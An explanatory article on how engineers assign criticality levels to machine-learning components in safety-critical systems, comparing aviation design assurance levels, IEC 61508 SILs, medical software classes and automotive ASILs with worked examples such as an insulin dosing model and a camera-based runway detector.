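# How AI components inside larger systems are assigned criticality levels

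## Hazards, components and the purpose of criticality levels

A criticality level is a grade that engineers give to one part of a safety-related system, such as an aircraft, a car or a medical device. The grade reflects how much the part could contribute to someone getting hurt, and it determines how much testing, review and documentation the part needs before use. Aviation, industrial control, car making, medicine and defence each have their own grading scheme. Engineers designed these schemes for hardware and hand-written software. Manufacturers now put machine learning into the same products, for instance to recognise pedestrians in a camera image or to recommend a drug dose, and someone has to decide which grade those parts get.

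### A pump with a dosing model

An infusion pump pushes fluid into a patient at a controlled rate. Suppose the manufacturer of an insulin pump used on hospital wards adds a dosing model, software that has learned from earlier patients' records to calculate an insulin rate from a patient's glucose measurements. The model is hypothetical, but the hazards around it are ordinary.

A system is a combination of parts that together perform one or more functions. This is roughly the definition in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises manufacturers on showing that aircraft systems are safe. A component is one of those parts, such as a motor, a battery, alarm software or a dosing model. A system can include more than the device itself. In *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the FDA, the US medical device regulator, counts the tubing,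 the network, the room, the nurse and the patient as parts of the infusion pump system.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Harm usually means injury or damage to health, but *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, also includes damage to property and the environment. The FDA lists four hazards for the pump system as a whole: an error in delivery (too much, too little or too late), the wrong drug, contamination, and traumatic injury such as a burn or an electric shock. None of these hazards is tied to a single component. An overdose can start with a broken valve, a stuck key, a nurse who enters the wrong concentration or a programming mistake. With the new part installed, it can also start with a bad recommendation.

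The analysis therefore runs from the system down to the component. *Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, treats safety as a property of a complete system in a given context, so a component's failures matter through their effects on the whole. For example, a dosing model's errors hurt no one while it runs only on a researcher's laptop, but they can kill someone if the same model controls a pump motor.

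Severity is how bad the worst credible outcome of a failure would be. A large insulin overdose can be fatal, so the dosing model scores high. The software that counts the pump's service hours scores low, as long as nothing else depends on the count. Risk combines severity with how often the harm happens. The National Academies give the examples of a reactor meltdown and a car crash, which differ greatly in both severity and frequency.

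Whether a bad recommendation reaches the patient depends on what surrounds the model. A mechanical stop that caps the flow is an external safeguard, and so is a nurse who checks each rate. If the pump acts on the model's figure without anyone's approval, the model has more authority, and a mistake passes through fewer checks. Safeguards that rely on people can also become less effective over time. The FDA's list of causes of pump hazards includes warnings that appear so often that the user ignores them. The schemes differ considerably in how much credit they give a component for external safeguards.

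Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence in a part. The FAA describes it as systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The FDA recommends that pump manufacturers present their assurance as a safety assurance case, which consists of a claim (for example, that software faults will not cause an overdose), evidence such as test data, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim.

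### Why effort follows the level

Engineers cannot test every component exhaustively, because some have too many possible combinations of inputs. If the dosing model takes ten inputs and each can have a hundred values, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer testing a million per second would need about three million years. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems but regards it as impossible or impractical for complex and integrated ones, where engineers may be unable to determine all the states the system can be in. For those systems, engineers have to sample, review and analyse instead. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) adds that testing alone will rarely suffice where dependability must be high, and that the need for evidence at a reasonable cost ought to influence even the choice of programming language.

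So engineers ration their effort, and in aviation they do this according to how severely a malfunction could affect the aircraft. For passenger entertainment, which is at the lowest level, a manufacturer has to show little more than that the system will not start a fire, shock anyone or disturb other equipment. Software nearer the flight controls requires much more work. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts 66 objectives for the highest of the five levels in the 1992 edition of the aviation guidelines, and 28 for the second-lowest.

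The manufacturer usually proposes the level because it knows the design and carries out the hazard analysis. Another party then accepts the proposal. For an aircraft, the regulator establishes which rules apply, the applicant proposes how to meet them, and the regulator decides whether the result complies. Engineers employed by the companies and approved by the FAA do much of the checking in between. Rushby grants that this can look like companies policing themselves. The counterargument is that insiders may know the system better than any outside reviewer, and that the arrangement allows far more people to do the checking.

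For the pump, the manufacturer files its analysis and the FDA reviews it, partly against data from pumps already in use. Defence works differently because the government is also the customer. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the current edition of that standard. Under any of these arrangements, a higher level costs the proposer money, so the proposer has a reason to argue for a lower one.

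### Wear and design error

The pump's motor and its software fail in different ways, and the difference explains the odd form that software levels take.

Motors wear out, and a manufacturer can estimate the failure rate by running a thousand of them and counting the failures. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics in industry, this is a random hardware failure, which happens at a random time and results from some form of degradation. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, finds the definition of random failure incomplete and gives the example of stray photons that flip a bit in memory even though nothing has worn out.

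The division is still useful, because duplication, the usual remedy for wear, does not protect against systematic faults. A systematic fault is in the product from the day it ships but causes a failure only when particular circumstances trigger it. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, lists as triggers a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, or wrong data from a sensor or an operator. Two copies of the same faulty program fail together when given the same input. With wear, if each of two motors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the causes are independent, the chance that both fail that day is 1 in 100 million.

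IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic, but statistics can still apply to them. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains why, in reply to some engineers who conclude from this classification that statistics have no place in the analysis of software. A program that fails on one input will always fail on that input, but if inputs arrive at random, the failures have a rate.

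Very low failure rates are hard to measure. Suppose that failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). The FAA associates a rate of one per billion hours with catastrophic failures. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below that, the chance of seeing no failures at that rate must fall to 0.05, which happens when λT is about 3. This requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand machines in parallel. If a failure occurs and the developers fix it, the changed software counts as a new item and the test must start again.

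Testing can demonstrate that software meets less demanding targets, and IEC 61508 recommends statistical tests. Aviation's software guidelines, however, give no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data, because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the passage. The US military position is similar. Under MIL-STD-882E, severity and probability are not enough on their own to assess software, so analysts consider severity together with the degree of control the software has over the hardware. A tutorial from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, reproduces the relevant clause.

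Software therefore gets a level of rigour, meaning a set of required tasks and documentation, rather than a failure rate like a motor's. Even in schemes with numerical targets, such as IEC 61508, the target applies to the safety function as a whole.

### Where a learned component falls

Engineers mostly use "AI component" to mean a learned component, one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Examples include the dosing model, a vision system that labels pedestrians, and a controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, also counts, although it wasn't built for one function. A table of hand-written dosing rules does not count, even if it is marketed as AI.

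Learned components fit on the systematic side of the division, though a little awkwardly. Once trained, the dosing model will normally make the same mistake whenever it gets the same input, and the mistake was there from the start. (Many language models add some randomness to their output, so an error may show up on one run and not the next, but the tendency to err is just as built in.) Unlike with an ordinary software bug, no programmer can point to the faulty line, and the makers expect errors. The National Academies judge that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect.

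A learned component also has an error rate from its tests, but this is weaker evidence than a motor's failure rate because it holds only for the mix of cases in the test. The National Academies describe medical imaging systems that are trained on data from a university hospital and then used at a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Errors can increase there even though nothing in the system has degraded.

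### Two claims underneath every scheme

All the schemes assume that engineers know what a component is for when they set its level, because otherwise they could not identify the worst credible outcome. The FDA asks a pump manufacturer to state where the pump will be used, how the fluid enters the body and which patients will receive it. A dosing model used for adults on a staffed ward has a different worst case from the same model used for newborns at home, and different people are available to respond if it makes an error. The National Research Council makes the general point that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to specify which respects and conditions it covers.

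This is hard even for conventional software. Rushby reports that essentially all known failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. A learned component may have no requirements document at all. The training data specify its function instead, and the National Academies point out that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. The claim is even harder to support for a general-purpose model.

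The schemes also rest on the claim that more rigour leads to fewer dangerous errors. Weaver and colleagues question this claim, which they call an assumption. Rushby asks why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure. The seriousness of a failure determines how rarely it may happen, but the tasks at each level are all about correctness, and the higher levels just contain more of them.

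One answer, which Rushby takes from earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, goes through the idea of perfection. Perfect software never suffers a safety failure however long it runs. That is more than correctness, because correct software only matches its written requirements, and those can be mistaken. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but one can hold that it possibly is, and that extra rigour makes this more likely. Then:

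P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Industries put their effort into different factors. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and require enough random testing to show that the second, the chance that imperfect software fails, is below about 1 in 1,000 demands. If they accepted that modest assurance brings the chance of imperfection under 1 in 10, tests would need to show only 1 in 100, at much lower cost. Aviation assumes that imperfect software will fail, so it relies entirely on reducing the first factor, which is what the levels are meant to do.

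The formula explains how rigour could work, but it does not establish how much any given task lowers the chance of imperfection. The National Research Council judged that existing certification schemes had a mixed record.

### Levels, regulatory classes and the schemes in use

A component's criticality level is different from the regulatory class of the product that contains it, though the two are easy to confuse. The FDA puts infusion pumps in class II. That class applies to the whole device and determines its route to market. For a pump, the manufacturer normally has to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Class III devices go through the more demanding premarket approval. The FDA also has a documentation level, which determines how much the manufacturer must submit about the software and is generally "Enhanced" for infusion pumps.

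The manufacturer grades the dosing model separately from the device, under the medical software standard IEC 62304. One class II pump can contain a dosing model at the highest software class and a service-hour counter at the lowest, if the manufacturer can show that the counter cannot disturb the dosing. The device class and the software classes can also change independently. For example, a pump that a manufacturer submits as part of a class III system has to follow the class III route even if its code has not changed.

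The main schemes require engineers to answer different questions, and their letters and numbers do not follow the same order. For example, A is the highest level in aviation but the lowest class in medical software.

| Scheme | Field | Levels, lowest to highest | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design assurance level (DAL) | Aviation | E, D, C, B, A | How severe is the worst effect on the aircraft if the function fails? |
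| Safety integrity level (SIL), from IEC 61508 | Industrial control | 1, 2, 3, 4 | How far must this safety function reduce the risk? |
| Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ISO 26262 | Cars | QM (ordinary quality management), A, B, C, D | How severe is the harm, how often does the situation arise, and can the people involved still avert it? |
| IEC 62304 class | Medical software | A, B, C | What harm remains possible after protections outside the software have acted? |
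| Software criticality index, from MIL-STD-882E | US defence | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | How severe is the mishap, and how much control does the software have? |

Writers sometimes apply one field's labels to another field's systems, which can mislead readers. The National Academies, for example, use fly-by-wire flight controls to illustrate SIL 4, although aviation assigns those controls a DAL.

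## Levels set by severity: aviation's design assurance levels

In aviation, a component's grade depends on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft and the people in or near it. How likely the failure is does not directly affect the grade. Four documents set out the method. The FAA's circular on system design defines the severity classes. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes ARP4754B on developing aircraft systems and ARP4761A on assessing their safety. DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers software.

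These documents are guidance, not law. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the software guidance from the European regulator EASA, allows a manufacturer to use another method if it gives an equivalent level of safety and EASA approves it. In practice, almost every civil aircraft manufacturer follows the four documents.

### The functional hazard assessment

A manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list what the aircraft and its systems do and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. They do this early, while the design can still change. At the level of the whole aircraft, the list doesn't depend on the technology. For example, "show the pilots their airspeed" is a function whether the display is a dial or a screen.

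Airspeed also shows why engineers consider loss and malfunction separately. If the display goes blank, the pilots know at once and turn to the standby instrument. If it shows a believable but wrong figure, they may slow the aircraft until the wings no longer produce enough lift.

Each answer describes a failure condition. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, equates the term with what other industries call a hazard. The description includes the phase of flight and any relevant weather or outside event, since a failure that is harmless at the gate may be deadly on take-off. Engineers also have to consider failures together. The FAA warns that conditions that are minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. Such combinations are harder to spot when one system contributes to many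 functions.

The engineers then put each failure condition into one of five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that standardises the criteria for large aircraft, added the hazardous class to the US regulation. Earlier US guidance only implied a class between major and catastrophic, while the European authorities kept an explicit one.

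The class does not depend on whether the law requires the equipment. An autopilot is optional, but its failure can be catastrophic, while the failure of position lights, which every airliner must have, may be no worse than minor.

Bad weather or a long diversion can make a failure more severe, and a second system that still performs the same job can make it less severe. The pilots' response can also reduce the severity, but before a manufacturer counts on that response, it has to check that the system gives the warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they have a reasonable chance of acting correctly in time.

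Credit for the pilots' response is close to all or nothing. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to assign a probability to pilot error, so the analysis may assume that the pilots respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. The manufacturer must also work out what happens if they respond late or not at all. If the consequences are severe, the warning can face extra requirements, but the failure condition doesn't necessarily move into a higher class.

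### From class to level

ARP4754B assigns a functional development assurance level (FDAL) to each function and an item development assurance level (IDAL) to each piece of software or electronic hardware that carries it out. The class of the function's most severe failure condition determines the FDAL. The older name, "design assurance level", is still common. According to the *DO-178C Technical Briefing* from LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools, the manufacturer first sets the level from severity and then allocates it to the hardware and software of each subsystem.

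For example, if a loss of pitch control would be catastrophic, the pitch control function has FDAL A. A program that performs this function on its own has IDAL A. If the program also runs a cabin display, it stays at A, because its most demanding function sets its level. A manufacturer can sometimes assign items a lower level than their function's when independent items back each other up.

The table gives the full mapping, together with the number of objectives that developers must meet under DO-178C.

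| Class | Typical worst effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives | Of these, with independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 30 or 33 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 18 or 21 |
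| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or increase in workload, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 5 or 8 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or increase in workload | No calculation required (10⁻³ for reference) | D | 26 | 2 or 5 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 | 0 |

The figure of one in a billion for catastrophic failures comes from Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. It concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to check this turned out to be onerous, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

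10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA has kept the number because safety in service has been acceptable, but does not treat it as a target accident rate. A catastrophic failure condition also must not result from any single failure, however reliable the part.

The probability target and the level are each derived separately from severity. Pai explains that in conventional systems manufacturers allocate the probability targets to hardware only, because the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure rates. Level A therefore does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The *DO-178C Guidance* from Rapita Systems, another supplier of testing tools, makes this easy to misread by printing a failure rate in the same row as each software level.

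### What each level requires

DO-178C lists objectives and mostly leaves developers to decide how to meet them. One objective is that the source code can be traced to the requirements it implements. Some objectives need independent checking, which means that someone other than the author must verify a requirement or piece of code.

Published counts of the independent objectives for levels A to D differ. Rapita Systems lists 33, 21, 8 and 5, while another common count is 30, 18, 5 and 2. Rapita's figures are higher by three at every level, so the two counts probably follow different conventions.

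The steps between levels are very uneven. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructs the argument behind the objectives, starting at level D and adding what each higher level requires. At level D, developers show that the software's high-level requirements satisfy the system's requirements, and that the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements. They can treat everything between those requirements and the program almost as a black box.

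Level C adds 36 objectives, most of which require developers to write detailed low-level requirements, check the architecture, and review the source code against both. Level B adds only seven more, such as checks that the design suits the computer it will run on, but it requires much more of the verification to be independent. Level A adds another two. One concerns machine code that the compiler generates and that developers cannot trace to the source code. The other requires a demanding form of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

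Coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised the code. Suppose that a program lets an autopilot continue an approach only if the camera sees the runway and, in addition, either the radio beam or the satellite position is valid. Here are four tests of that decision:

| Test | Camera sees runway | Radio beam valid | Satellite position valid | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Continue |
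| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stop |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stop |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Continue |

Level D has no coverage requirement of this kind. At level C the tests must run every statement at least once, and test 1 may be enough for that. At level B they must also make each decision come out both true and false, which tests 1 and 2 do. But if a programmer had reversed the satellite check, so that the program treated a valid position as invalid and vice versa, the program would still pass both tests.

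MC/DC requires developers to show that each condition can change the result on its own. Tests 1 and 2 do this for the camera, tests 1 and 3 for the radio beam, and tests 3 and 4 for the satellite position. The reversed check fails tests 3 and 4. Trying every combination would take only eight tests here, but a decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, while MC/DC can require as few as 11 tests.

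The number of objectives is a poor guide to effort, since MC/DC can take a great deal of work but counts as only one objective out of 71. Level A now has five more objectives than Rushby counted in the 1992 edition, but these don't necessarily make the current edition stricter. Some of them had been implicit in the old edition, and Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, reports that the industry wanted to revise the text "without raising the bar" because it considered the balance between effort and confidence about right. The committee also had to justify to its governing body any proposal to change the number of levels or how they correspond to severity, and the five levels stayed as they were.

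### A runway detector on a display and in an autopilot

Suppose a manufacturer fits an airliner with a camera and a neural network that finds the runway in the image. In the first version, the system draws an outline around the runway on a cockpit display. The pilots fly the approach with the usual radio guidance, and their procedures forbid them to rely on the outline.

The function is to show the pilots where the runway is. It can fail if the outline disappears, appears where there is no runway, or marks the wrong strip of tarmac. Engineers can list these failures without knowing how the network recognises a runway. The FAA makes the same point about systems that predict windshear, a sudden change in wind. The software may be complex, but its potential failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and the loss of the prediction.

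If the outline disappears, the pilots lose a convenience. An outline around a taxiway parallel to the runway is more serious, because landing on an occupied taxiway could kill many people. But to land there, the pilots would have to disregard both the radio guidance and the view from the window. If the manufacturer can show that they will notice that the outline disagrees with these and continue on their instruments, the error only slightly increases their workload. The failure condition is then minor, the function has FDAL D, and the detector has IDAL D, which gives its developers 26 objectives to meet.

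Pai describes a similar case on the ground. A camera and a neural network detect No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, and the system warns the pilots if they approach a restricted area. The safety assessment rates both a missing alert and a faulty one as minor, because the pilots still look for the signs themselves and the system is only an extra layer of protection. The same equipment can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis and notes that this affects the safety assessment.

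A small change in use can raise the level of the runway display. Suppose an airline wants to use the outline for night landings at airports without radio guidance. The pilots would have less to check it against, so they might follow a wrong outline for part of the approach before breaking off. That would significantly reduce the safety margin, so the failure condition is major and the level is C.

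In the second version, the network guides the landing by sending the runway's position to the autopilot, which steers the aircraft to touchdown. If the detector stops with a clear warning at 1,000 feet, the pilots can take over or climb away. A wrong position close to the ground is much worse. An airliner approaching at 140 knots on a standard three-degree slope descends about 12 feet per second, so it reaches the ground roughly eight seconds after passing 100 feet. Pai's taxiing example allows a pilot three seconds to react. If the landing pilots also took three seconds, they would have about five more to understand the problem and stop the descent. The manufacturer could hardly rely on them to recover in that time, so the failure condition is catastrophic.

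The function therefore has FDAL A, and the detector has IDAL A if nothing else supplies the position. The developers must now meet 71 objectives instead of 26, even if the network has not changed. They may not be able to meet them all, even without the limits that EASA places on machine learning.

Even at Level A, the detector would not be acceptable as the only source of guidance, because a single failure could then cause a catastrophe. Adding a second copy of the same network wouldn't solve this. The FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent, and both copies would probably misidentify the same taxiway as the runway.

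In an intermediate design, the autopilot must hand over to the pilots at 500 feet, about 40 seconds before touchdown. The failure condition might be major or hazardous, depending on how quickly pilots in a simulator notice that the aircraft is lined up with the wrong strip.

### Grading without a failure rate

The main attraction of the severity rule is that nobody has to guess how often software will fail. A new runway detector has no service history, and any early estimate of its error rate would come from a manufacturer that saves money if the level is low. Evidence about the effects of a failure is easier to get, because pilots can fly the approach in a simulator with a false outline on the display and the regulator can look at the results. The manufacturer can also set a provisional level before anyone writes the code, so the developers know from the start what evidence they will need.

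The rule fits learned components less well because they have measurable error rates. A network that misses one runway in a hundred gets the same level as one that misses one in a million if both do the same job. Pai expects regulators to require numerical safety targets for learned components in addition to levels, and notes that current guidance does not explain how to turn such a target into a performance requirement for the network.

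The rule still involves some judgements about likelihood. Engineers need to consider a combination of aggravating circumstances only if they expect the circumstances to occur together. They also have to decide whether the pilots will cope, which is partly a judgement about how likely the pilots are to fail. Engineers make these judgements as part of choosing the severity class, so they are less visible than a numerical probability would be.

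The drawback of the rule is that it depends entirely on the worst case the engineers imagine. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements its users receive. The developers of the runway display could meet all 26 objectives for level D without learning that pilots had begun to trust the outline more than their instruments. Even experienced people can make wrong assumptions about pilots, as they did for the Boeing 737 MAX.

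A manufacturer that argues a failure condition down from major to minor avoids 36 objectives and nearly all of the work inside the black box. Arguing it down from catastrophic to hazardous avoids only two objectives, although it also avoids MC/DC and some of the independent checking. Yet major and minor differ largely in whether the reduction in safety margins is "significant" or "slight", and advisory systems such as the runway display are likely to fall close to that boundary.

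The FAA tries to limit the harm from misjudging severity. It wants engineers from several disciplines to classify failure conditions, recommends early discussion with the regulator, and expects the manufacturer to update the hazard assessment as the design develops. If a manufacturer cannot validate an assumption that matters to the result, it should make the analysis or the design more conservative. For the runway display, that could mean rating a misleading outline as major until simulator trials show that pilots reject it.

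## Levels set by risk: SIL in industry and ASIL in cars

Aviation sets a part's level by the worst effect of its failure, regardless of how often that failure would matter. Industrial plants and car makers also consider how likely the harm is, so the parts that guard against a dangerous situation can have a lower level if it comes up only once in a century or if the people involved can usually avert the harm. The main standard for industry is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. ISO 26262 adapts it for cars, with a different method for calculating the level.

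### SIL as an amount of risk reduction

IEC 61508 assigns safety integrity levels (SILs) to safety functions, which are chains of equipment that bring a plant or machine to a safe state. For example, a pressure sensor, a programmable controller and a valve can together shut off the flow into a tank before it bursts. The SIL is the level of reliability required of the whole chain.

The measure of reliability depends on how often the function has to act. If that is less than once a year on average, which counts as low demand, engineers use the probability that the function fails when the plant needs it. If the function acts more often or runs all the time, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the bands:

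| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The risk reduction factor is the inverse of the failure probability. A function that fails once in 200 demands lets through one dangerous event in 200, so its factor is 200, which puts it in SIL 2. In continuous use, SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure every 11 to 114 years.

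Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* describes process shutdown as a typical SIL 2 function and last-line protection, such as isolating an oil well, as typically SIL 3. Railway signalling often needs SIL 4. Some other industries exclude SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic to build and run a function that reliable.

### From a tolerable accident rate to a SIL

Lundteigen works through the case of a tank whose pressure would exceed its design limit once every five years if nothing intervened. The company will tolerate this once in 10,000 years. The required risk reduction is the ratio of the two rates:

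(1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000

If a single safety function has to provide all of the risk reduction, it may fail at most once in 2,000 demands. That is a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which falls in SIL 3.

The company can also split the required risk reduction between two protections. Suppose it fits a mechanical relief valve that fails 5% of the time. The electronic function is then allowed to fail 1% of the time, because 0.05 × 0.01 is again 5 × 10⁻⁴. A probability of exactly 1% lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen takes the stricter level. The electronic function therefore drops from SIL 3 to SIL 2, although the tank is as dangerous as before. The multiplication is valid only if the two protections are independent.

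The required SIL also depends on how much risk the company tolerates. If it accepted a burst once in 1,000 years, the risk reduction factor would be 200 and a single function would need only SIL 2. Authorities, companies or society set these limits, depending on the industry. Norway's offshore oil and gas companies often set the limit at once in 10,000 years for the loss of a main safety function such as the escape routes.

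When a function is in continuous use, its own failure creates the hazard, so there is no separate demand rate and the tolerable rate gives the SIL directly. A tolerable rate of once in 10,000 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is again SIL 3.

The plant's ordinary control system, which keeps the pressure steady from day to day, is outside this scheme as long as the safety functions are separate from it. Engineers may credit it with reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most, because a larger credit would treat it as a safety function. A plant could therefore put a learned model in the ordinary control system without giving it a SIL. The model's mistakes would still affect what the safety function must achieve, because they would make the pressure rise too far more often. If that happened nearly once a year instead of once every five years, the safety function would have to reduce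 the risk by a factor of almost 10,000, which is the strictest end of SIL 3.

### Techniques for each SIL

For software, the SIL mainly determines how developers have to work. IEC 61508 contains tables that grade techniques at each SIL. Developers must use mandatory techniques, and they have to explain why if they omit a highly recommended one. They can replace a recommended technique without justification, but they should justify using one that is marked as not recommended.

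At every SIL, IEC 61508 highly recommends a strongly typed programming language, which lets the compiler catch many mistakes. It highly recommends automated checks for error-prone language features at SIL 3 and 4, but makes no recommendation about them at SIL 1 and 2. Other techniques apply at all levels but have to be more effective at the higher ones. For example, developers must always document each step, but the required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4.

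Manufacturers base rules for their customers on the tables. For one of its industrial safety controllers, ABB lets engineers use diagrams of connected function blocks up to SIL 3, but step-by-step sequence charts only up to SIL 2. It also allows text-based code up to SIL 3 if the code contains no loops.

Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI at all, but the chip maker Analog Devices, in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the edition marks AI as not recommended above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. On the second reading, a manufacturer could still use AI above SIL 1 with a good enough justification. Lundteigen's reasons for doubt, such as the lack of an explicit specification and reviewable code, apply on either reading. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British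 engineering institution, concludes that developers will need alternative safety arguments because AI development methods differ so much from those in the tables.

### Whether the techniques deliver the failure rate

A SIL combines a target failure rate with a list of techniques. Bishop (2005) argues in *SILs and Software* that the link between the two has no technical basis. At best the link holds on average, yet companies treat compliance with the list as proof that they have achieved the rate.

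To show what the rates demand, Bishop uses a formula for the worst case. If a program starts testing with N dangerous faults, and developers fix each one the first time it causes a failure, then after T hours of realistic testing the rate of dangerous failures λ is at most

λ ≤ N ÷ (e × T), where e ≈ 2.718

With 10,000 hours of testing, the program is certain to meet the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour only if N, the number of dangerous faults averaged over many programs, is below about 0.27. That means a chance of at least 73% that the program has no dangerous faults. For SIL 4 the chance has to be 99.97%. The chance of having no dangerous faults is similar to the probability of perfection that Rushby uses to explain aviation's levels. Each step up in SIL requires ten times fewer dangerous faults, and Bishop finds it hard to determine how much of that reduction the extra techniques achieve.

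Bishop also gives figures from a real project that followed a SIL 1 process and had 200,000 lines of new code. The developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimates that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the guaranteed time between dangerous failures from the formula was only 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. The formula may well have been too pessimistic, but 3,000 hours is far too short to show that the software met the 100,000-hour requirement. The system still met its actual safety requirements because protections outside the software limited the danger.

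Program size is another difficulty. Good commercial practice can achieve about three faults per thousand lines, which means three faults in a thousand-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program. The same techniques are therefore unlikely to produce the same failure rate in both.

The usual view is that software by itself has no SIL. *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, part of the automation company Omron's guidance on the standard, explains "SIL 3 software" as shorthand for software whose developers used techniques suitable for a SIL 3 function. The standard calls this systematic capability. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, one contributor describes it as deliberately non-numerical. A systematic capability of 3 means that the software is suitable for a SIL 3 function, but it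 does not specify a failure rate.

This reply corrects the misuse that Bishop complains about, but it doesn't remove the problem. Lundteigen says the techniques are meant to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible relative to the SIL, which is a claim about a rate. The tank's safety function achieves 5 × 10⁻⁴ only if its software adds almost nothing to the failures of the sensor and the valve. This is believable for a short program that compares a pressure with a limit, but much harder to believe of a neural network that misses one object in a thousand in its own tests. Statistical testing can't easily settle the matter at SIL 4 either. IEC 61508 highly recommends it there, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also acknowledges the method's limits.

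### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers start from a malfunction in a particular driving situation, for instance a loss of braking on a wet motorway. They rate how bad the injuries could be (severity, S), how common the situation is (exposure, E) and whether the people involved can still avoid harm (controllability, C). The descriptions below follow ISO 26262 and its accompanying guidance:

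| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | So unlikely that engineers can ignore it | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of drivers or other road users avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year, or under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% avoid harm |
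| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Monthly or more often, or 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | (not used) | Almost every drive, or over 10% of driving time | (not used) |

A lookup table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the same level. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower is QM, or ordinary quality management. Half of the 36 combinations are QM.

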